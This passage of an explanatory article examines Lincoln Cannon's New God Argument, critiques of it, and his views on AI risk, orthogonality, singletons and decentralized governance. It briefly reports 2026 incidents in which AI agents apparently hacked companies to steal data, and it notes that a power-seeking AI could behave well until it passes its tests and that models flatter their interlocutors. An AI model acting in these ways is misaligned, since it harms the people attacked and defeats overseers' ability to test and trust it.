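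The 2010 version also allowed that a civilization might survive through good defences without becoming kinder. Version 4.0 omits this possibility, so its three-way premise excludes a civilization of selfish people who are well protected from one another. Cannon calls the new formulation stronger. It is logically stronger because it rules out more, but it therefore needs more support.

### Wójtowicz's critique

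The Polish philosopher Marek Wójtowicz examined the argument line by line in *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God* (2025). He used the text of the 2022 chapter, which has the wording of version 3.3, so his objections need testing against version 4.0.

Wójtowicz first questions the word "probably", which people in a survey he cites took to mean anything from 45% to 85%. If 45% counts as probable, something and its opposite can both be probable, and Cannon can no longer eliminate one option by assuming the other. The deduction works only if "probably" means more than 50%. Cannon (2025), in *Marek Wójtowicz on the New God Argument*, accepts this and sees no problem with it. Version 4.0 also needs this definition for its Courage Assumption, which is now that humanity probably will not become extinct. The 2022 text assumed outright that it will not.

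The definition does not solve everything, as an invented example (from neither Cannon nor Wójtowicz) shows. Suppose that extinction and centralization each have a probability of 0.3, and that one of the three outcomes must occur. Extinction and centralization are then both unlikely, as Cannon assumes, but the probability of compassion is only guaranteed to be at least 0.4. To guarantee more than half, the first two probabilities would have to add up to less than half.

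Cannon's wording avoids this problem only because he puts "probably" inside each option. He assumes that at least one of the three outcomes is more likely than not, which is a stronger claim than that one of them must occur. In the example, one of them is certain to occur but none has to be more likely than not, so his premise can be false. His conclusion follows if the premise is true, but he still has to give a reason to believe the premise.

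He could reply that the conclusion is about what superhuman civilizations would be like if they existed, so only the futures in which we survive should count. The probability of compassion would then be 0.4 out of 0.7, or about 57%. This is a reasonable reading of "would be", but it removes extinction from the calculation, so the argument then depends entirely on whether decentralized power produces compassion.

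The God Conclusion has a similar gap. In his reply to Wójtowicz, Cannon uses "God" for a superhumanity that is more compassionate than we are and that created our world, so he needs both claims to be true. If each has a probability of 0.6, the probability of both is 0.36 if they are independent, and could be as low as 0.2 if they are never both false. Each half can therefore be probable while a compassionate creator is improbable.

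### From power to compassion

Wójtowicz accepts that a future civilization would have more destructive capacity, but objects to the inference that it would therefore be more compassionate. Cannon's main reason in 2022 was that humanity will probably stagnate or destroy itself unless it becomes more compassionate. Wójtowicz finds this "hardly convincing". He also asks whether the compassion would be for other superhumans, animals, or artificial intelligences.

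Version 4.0 answers the first complaint better than the 2022 text did. If nobody can dominate, everybody has to cooperate, and Cannon expects superhuman cooperation to be "practically indistinguishable from compassion". This plausibly explains how powerful agents might come to treat one another, but not how they would treat anyone else. People cooperate closely to run slaughterhouses without any benefit to the animals, and a creator has even less to fear from the people in a simulation than a farmer has from a cow.

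The 2008 argument about creators who have creators would help here, but Cannon no longer includes it. Bostrom had suggested the idea as speculation. If nobody can be sure of living in the original world, everybody has some reason to behave well in case their simulators are judging them. The argument also requires creators to guess what their own creators would reward, which might not be kindness.

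Cannon has known about this kind of objection for a long time. *Compassion Argument* lists his reply to Joshua Fox, who had argued that superintelligence need not lead to benevolence, whether sincere or strategic. In his reply to Wójtowicz, Cannon conceded that the steps in the Compassion Argument "merit more explanation". Version 4.0, which appeared fourteen months later, devotes one sentence to the connection between decentralization and compassion.

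### Descendants and creators

Wójtowicz also argues that Cannon contradicts himself by assuming that superhumanity comes from humanity and then concluding that humanity comes from superhumanity. Cannon answers that superhumanity can exist both before and after us "in different instantiations", just as a person can be both a descendant and an ancestor. Cannon is right, and version 4.0 makes this much clearer by distinguishing "we, as a superhuman civilization" from "a superhuman civilization" that created our world. Wójtowicz's charge of circularity fails for the same reason, because the Courage Assumption is about our descendants and does not assume the creator that Cannon is arguing for.

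The clearer wording exposes a different weakness. Cannon assumes that *we* will decentralize power, but draws a conclusion about superhuman civilizations in general, including the one that created us. The jump was hard to notice in the older versions because "superhumanity" covered both. His partial defence is that if our creators made a world that emulates their own history, they probably started out much like us, so our future is some evidence of what they became. But it is weak evidence about one particular civilization, especially when we are still taking our own future on trust.

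Decentralization also makes it less clear who the creator would be. Bostrom points out that a civilization will run simulations unless nearly all its members lack the desire or the means to, or it effectively bans simulations. Decentralized power makes such a ban harder to enforce, which supports Cannon's assumption that we will create many worlds. But it also lets any sufficiently powerful member create one, so our creator might be the least compassionate member of a compassionate civilization.

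A compassionate creator might decide against making a world with so much suffering. Bostrom considers an ethical ban on simulations for this reason, though he doubts that creating a human race is immoral. Cannon answers on religious grounds that suffering is an unavoidable risk of making people who can become creators themselves. A secular transhumanist has no particular reason to accept that. Without that answer, the more compassionate Cannon expects superhuman civilizations to be, the less confident he should be that they would create a world like ours.

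### What trust can do

The asteroid example shows why Cannon prefers trust to proof. Trust is useful when it changes what people do, and people can influence whether they go extinct and how power is distributed, but not whether somebody created their world. A patient may have good reason to trust that she will recover, because hope helps her keep up a difficult treatment. But this benefit gives her no reason to think that last week's scan was clear, even if she is unlikely to recover unless it was.

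Cannon can still say that an atheist's beliefs ought to be consistent, which is the most persuasive part of his case. If she confidently expects our descendants to simulate many worlds like ours, she should take seriously the idea that we are in a simulation. But she can also make her beliefs consistent by giving up that expectation. Cannon acknowledged this in 2015 when he wrote that reasons to doubt God may also be reasons to doubt our own superintelligent potential. An atheist does not have to doubt much of that potential, because she can expect our descendants to cure ageing, become far more intelligent and share power fairly, and doubt only that they will want to create many worlds like this one.

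## What does he say about the risks and governance of AI?

Cannon's first advice about artificial intelligence was that people should merge with it. In *Messianic Postures toward Artificial Intelligence*, Cannon (2008) discussed the forecast that AI will overtake the brightest human minds and then direct its own development. He thought this forecast overlooked that human minds are changing too, since people already keep part of their intelligence in their pockets and on the internet. He therefore expected AI to become gradually indistinguishable from human minds instead of surpassing them. He still thought a "hard break" between the two was worth considering, mainly because he wanted to avoid it.

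The title refers to the ways people look forward to a Messiah. Many wait passively, some try to create the conditions for his arrival, and others take on the Messiah's work themselves. Cannon thought that people who hoped to build a friendly AI too often tried to create the conditions for a saviour outside themselves. He wanted them to take the new power into themselves through what he called the "sacrament of human enhancement".

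People now use AI constantly, but using it on a phone does not make their brains faster, and some AI systems act on their own. Peters, in *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson*, recounts two incidents from 2026. OpenAI reported that one of its autonomous agents had hacked the startup Hugging Face to steal data, and Anthropic reported that its model Claude had hacked into three other companies. These incidents look more like the hard break than the gradual merger.

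Cannon's tone had become more urgent by 2023, when he wrote *Our Spiritual and Technological Evolution*. He still called AI an extension of human intelligence, but only "for now". He warned that without a "profound synthesis" of human and machine intelligence, AI would almost certainly enslave or annihilate us. He did not want to shackle AI with "all-too-human values", but insisted that its development must not come at the expense of human welfare. In *The Urgency of Superintelligent Communion* (March 2026), he wrote that the central risk is machine intelligence that "diverges from human interests", however intelligent it is. His remedy was "intimate integration" under a shared purpose, which he expects religion to supply. He added that the opportunity to shape superhuman intelligence will not last.

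None of these three texts explains how people would physically integrate with AI. This matters because a person whose thinking depends on an AI is easier for that AI, or its owner, to manipulate. Cannon proposes integration as the way to make AI share our interests, but integration is safe only if the AI already shares them.

### Can a superintelligence want anything at all?

How likely AI is to diverge depends partly on how intelligence and goals are related. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis. It holds, with some caveats, that an agent's intelligence can vary independently of its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake. If Bostrom is right, a machine far more intelligent than any person could have counting grains of sand as its only final goal.

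Bostrom had called the constraints on his thesis "weak", but the same month Cannon (2012) argued in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?* that at least two of them are strong. A simple agent lacks the memory for a complex goal, so countless goals are beyond it. An agent also cannot keep a goal that undermines the agent itself. Bostrom's example was a clever mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay clever for long. Cannon extended the point to agents that destroy the surroundings they depend on.

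In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?*, Cannon (2014) noticed that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* kept the constraints but no longer called them weak. Cannon (2015) proposed his alternative in *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis*. As an intelligence becomes more complex, the range of goals it can have expands, but some goals always remain impossible for it. Complexity is not the only limit, since humans are more complex than butterflies but may still be incapable of some goals that suit a butterfly.

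This refinement is reasonable, but it barely changes the danger. Cannon conceded in 2014 that Bostrom may have meant something like it. The clearest limit applies to simple minds, so a superintelligence would have more possible goals than we do. Cannon accepts this, and he warns people against carelessly assuming that a superintelligence will want what they want. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of Bostrom's thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Cannon's limits give no reason to think that the dangerous goals are impossible. An AI that didn't need people could kill them without undermining itself, and one that did might still kill them before it failed.

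Cannon's website now uses the same name for a more reassuring claim. In *Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis*, he says that a superintelligence that persists probably faces "requirements for cooperation and decentralization". Nothing in the 2015 article supports this claim, which needs a separate argument about power.

### The case against a singleton

Cannon (2021), in *Why Decentralization Is Essential to Human Thriving*, gives that argument in three steps:

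1. We generally cannot predict an intelligence's final goals from how intelligent it is, and the more complex it becomes, the less we can predict them.
2. Every intelligence needs resources. One that can get them without anyone's help may or may not harm others along the way, whereas one that needs help has to take others into account, which makes it more predictable.
3. We should therefore spread power so widely that every intelligence has to cooperate.

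The second step is sound as long as AI systems need people, as they do today to build chips and run power stations. If machines learn to do that work, a thousand AIs might still need one another without needing people. Cannon answers the related criticism that decentralized power is not inherently moral by saying that morality is essentially cooperation. That reply has the same weakness as his Compassion Argument, because powerful agents can cooperate at the expense of everyone else.

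Cannon's views on AI policy took shape in the spring of 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause on developing AI systems more powerful than the newest version of ChatGPT. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to shut the work down altogether. Max More, one of the transhumanists the MTA had hosted in 2010, opposed both proposals. In *AI Apocalypse*, Cannon (2023) agreed with Yudkowsky that the risk is "momentous" and with More that a moratorium would not work. He argued that secretive developers would carry on, and that cheaper hardware and better software would help them hide. He admitted that he did not know in detail what people should do, but thought they should work towards "formal decentralization of power".

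In *Blockchain Defenses Against the Singleton*, Cannon (2024) calls singletons the greatest threat to humanity's future and fears that a superintelligent one would use everything it knows about people to manipulate and enslave them. He does not expect the US government to help, because in its current form it is "the world's juiciest target" for a superintelligence, and giving the executive branch more power would make matters worse. He wants more formal decentralization, including decentralized regulation. Formal decentralization keeps the rule of law but spreads authority, as the US Constitution does among three branches and between federal and state governments. Cannon distinguishes it from anarchy and from a "passive libertarianism" that leaves bad actors alone.

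A blockchain, such as the one Bitcoin uses to track who owns what, is a record that many computers copy and update under shared rules, so no single operator can rewrite it. Cannon compares blockchains to the printing press, which he thinks made larger democracies practical. He values them mainly as experiments in governing without a central authority. He thinks even the scams are useful, because any such system must cope with people at their worst, and it is better to work out how before AI "upends everything around us". But he offers no design and says he doesn't know what the details will be.

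Blockchains would protect people less than this suggests. They make records hard to falsify, which could help people keep their savings or votes out of a tyrant's control. But they don't stop anyone from training a dangerous model, and an AI that tricks people into revealing their passwords can empty a cryptocurrency wallet as easily as a bank account. Many blockchain projects also give members votes in proportion to the tokens they hold, so a rich enough company or AI could buy control.

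In *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist*, Cannon (2025) agreed with Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, that fear of catastrophe could lead people into a totalitarian world state. He thought AI could help people resist such a state but acknowledged that it "could also empower centralization", so he rejected both indiscriminate acceleration and excessive caution.

### Does spreading AI spread the danger?

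The cryptocurrency site CryptoSlate ran an opinion piece titled *Open source AI might kill us. Closed AI could enslave us*. Of these two dangers, Cannon writes mostly about enslavement. As he summarises it, Yudkowsky's argument is that nobody can predict the point at which an AI becomes superhuman, so a laboratory could pass it without noticing, and then everyone on Earth would most likely die.

If that is right, each additional developer adds to the danger. For illustration, if each developer independently had a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake, a hundred developers would create a risk of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Bostrom made a more general version of the argument in 2019. He warned that if some future technology lets small groups cause mass destruction, civilization may not survive without much stronger policing and global governance.

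Cannon's own 2008 argument about cheap planet-destroying weapons starts from almost the same premise. It implies that people need to become kinder before they spread the power, and cannot count on decentralization to improve them afterwards.

He comes closest to answering this in the 2021 article, where he considers the criticism that removing a central power can lead to tribal warfare. He replies that tribalism only fragments power, while formal decentralization spreads it throughout a system by design. This addresses the danger of rival warlords better than the danger of one careless laboratory. His call for decentralized regulation is compatible with limits on dangerous AI, but he has not said which systems he would restrict or who would enforce the rules.

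*The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) proposes one such limit. Like Cannon, the article favors plural AI over centralized AI, but it would require people to prove who and where they are before using the most powerful and potentially dangerous capabilities. Less dangerous ones would stay open to everyone. Cannon could accept this without giving up his main position, although somebody would have to check identities and decide what counts as dangerous.

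### Who would be in charge?

Cannon also distrusts the people who might run a centralized system. In *The Vanguardism Trap*, Cannon (2026) complains that many rationalists want to centralize control of AI in the name of safety. The rationalists are a loose community that grew up partly around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking and AI. Cannon compares them to Lenin's vanguard, a trained elite that overrides everyone else because it thinks the stakes are too high for ordinary deliberation. He sees the same risk in Plato's philosopher-kings and in misused priesthood authority among Mormons.

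His argument comes from John Dewey, another American pragmatist. In this view, democracy is mainly a way for people to form and change their values, which experts cannot do for them. For example, an expert might estimate the chance of an AI disaster, but everyone should have a say in how much risk to accept in return for faster cures.

This is a good argument against letting a few experts choose humanity's future, but a weaker one against safety rules. Cannon does not name any rationalist who claims a right to rule, and limits on dangerous AI don't depend on special values, since nearly everybody wants to stay alive. Democracies can also choose central control, as they have for nuclear weapons. Cannon is milder than Thiel about AI safety researchers. He has listed several ideas he learned from Yudkowsky and others like him, while Thiel, Fortune (2026) reports, treats such researchers, including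 Yudkowsky, as unwittingly serving the Antichrist.

Cannon's argument from Dewey counts against rule by a superintelligence, even one that didn't favour a narrow elite. In "As One of Us", an article from autumn 2026, he takes up the proposal that rulers become tyrants because they can only contemplate the interests of a faction. On this view, a superintelligence that could understand and even empathise with practically everyone might govern for everyone. But however well it understood people's present wishes, they would still need to form new values together, and Cannon writes in "The Vanguardism Trap" that even "superintelligent Gods" cannot create some realities without us. Understanding people is also different from caring about them, since a swindler can understand his victims well and still cheat them.

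Cannon discussed the proposal with LincGPT, which he describes as an AI assistant trained on his own writings. It may help him find and extend his ideas, but it is poorly suited to challenging them.

### The theology behind the policy

An atheist could accept most of Cannon's policies, because he defends them with arguments about power and cooperation. His theology gives believers a further reason to support them:

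| What he would have people do | The theological claim he connects with it |
|---|---|
| Spread power under law | Godhood itself is decentralized, a community of Gods |
| Resist a one-world state | Centralized power is the Antichrist |
| Empower AIs that prove trustworthy | The gods gave bodies to trustworthy spirits |
| Integrate human and machine minds | Humanity becomes like God together, through theosis |

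The third of these comes from Cannon's *The Second War in Heaven*, a talk to the MTA's 2024 conference. In Mormon scripture, God's spirit children meet in a council before the Earth exists. Lucifer offers to redeem everyone in exchange for God's honour, while Christ leaves the glory to God. Lucifer loses, rebels and is cast out. In Cannon's retelling, the gods "accelerate" the spirits who would share power by giving them bodies, and "decelerate" those who would centralize it by withholding them. He wants humans to treat AI similarly, testing each system and upgrading only those that prove aligned with us. He calls this policy "decentralized acceleration".

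Conditional upgrades are a more specific proposal than anything in his essays on governance, but the story is a poor model for them. The gods can withhold bodies because no one else provides them. In a decentralized world, an AI that failed one developer's test could get its upgrade from another. An AI that wanted to seize power would also have a strong reason to behave well until it passed.

Cannon's hope about AI depends more on theology than his policies do. In "AI Apocalypse" he wrote that Yudkowsky is "probably" right about humanity's eventual destruction unless a superintelligence aligned with human values already exists. He thinks one might exist because of the New God Argument, so his hope is subject to all of that argument's difficulties. In the same article he equated alignment with Christ's atonement, which he understands as a deep reconciliation between minds. Engineers cannot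 test for such a reconciliation, though believers may find the idea inspiring.

On 7 July 2026, Cannon put some of these ideas to Claude Fable 5, then among Anthropic's most capable models, in *I Interviewed Fable 5 About Mormon Transhumanism* (Cannon, 2026). He had done a similar interview with OpenAI's GPT-3 five years earlier. When he asked about the movement's weaknesses, the model's reply mentioned the risk of hubris, dependence on a handful of thinkers, and reinterpretations of resurrection and atonement that may no longer be recognisably Mormon. He then invited a question, and the model's response was to ask what creators owe their creations. Cannon answered that humanity owes AI what God owes humanity, because AI is our "spirit child". He said we should give it opportunities to learn, grow and join in compassionate creation, even though this involves real risk and some suffering.

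The list of weaknesses is useful, and most of it matches what human critics have written. The model's warm agreement at the end is not evidence for Cannon's views, because language models tend to agree with the people they are talking to. Cannon had introduced himself as a founder of the MTA, and he closed with a leading question, asking whether the model could imagine anything "more worthy of our mutual trust".

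### The debate with the theologians

In 2026 Ted Peters, who had published Cannon's 2015 article, organised a debate among theologians and scholars of religion on the proposition that global society should support AI "for enhancing humanity and even generating a posthuman species". Peters invited Cannon, who affirmed the proposition in "My Affirmation of Superhumanity". In *Artificial Intelligence versus Agape Love*, Peters calls the vision of a posthuman superintelligence unrealistic and expects it to end in the kind of tragedy that follows a false messiah.

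Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Judaism at Arizona State University, argues against the proposition in Peters's series. She regards transhumanism as a programme for the "planned obsolescence" of humanity, in which AI first produces enhanced people, then hybrids of human and machine, and finally a world with no use for biological humans. She also blames AI for present harms, including job losses, surveillance by authoritarian governments, loneliness and damage to education. She would regulate AI carefully, hold its makers accountable, and tax technology companies to compensate people who have lost their livelihoods or whose work the companies used to train AI.

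Arvin Gouw, a medical researcher and theologian, replied that she conflates different things. Using AI to help diagnose cancer, he argued, does not commit anyone to a posthuman species or lead inevitably to one. He is right, but the proposition joins the two, so anyone who affirms all of it has to defend the second part as well. Calvin Mercer, a professor of religious studies, does so cautiously (in Peters, *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin Mercer*). He argues that humans and posthumans could live together without either losing its dignity. He claims only that Christians may legitimately support this future, whereas Cannon has long argued that Mormonism requires it.

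Tirosh-Samuelson warns that AI has given a new class of "tech oligarchs" unprecedented political power. Cannon, who opposes concentrated power of every kind, shares this fear. But her remedies require a government strong enough to tax and regulate the world's richest companies, and he worries that a superintelligence would capture such a government first.
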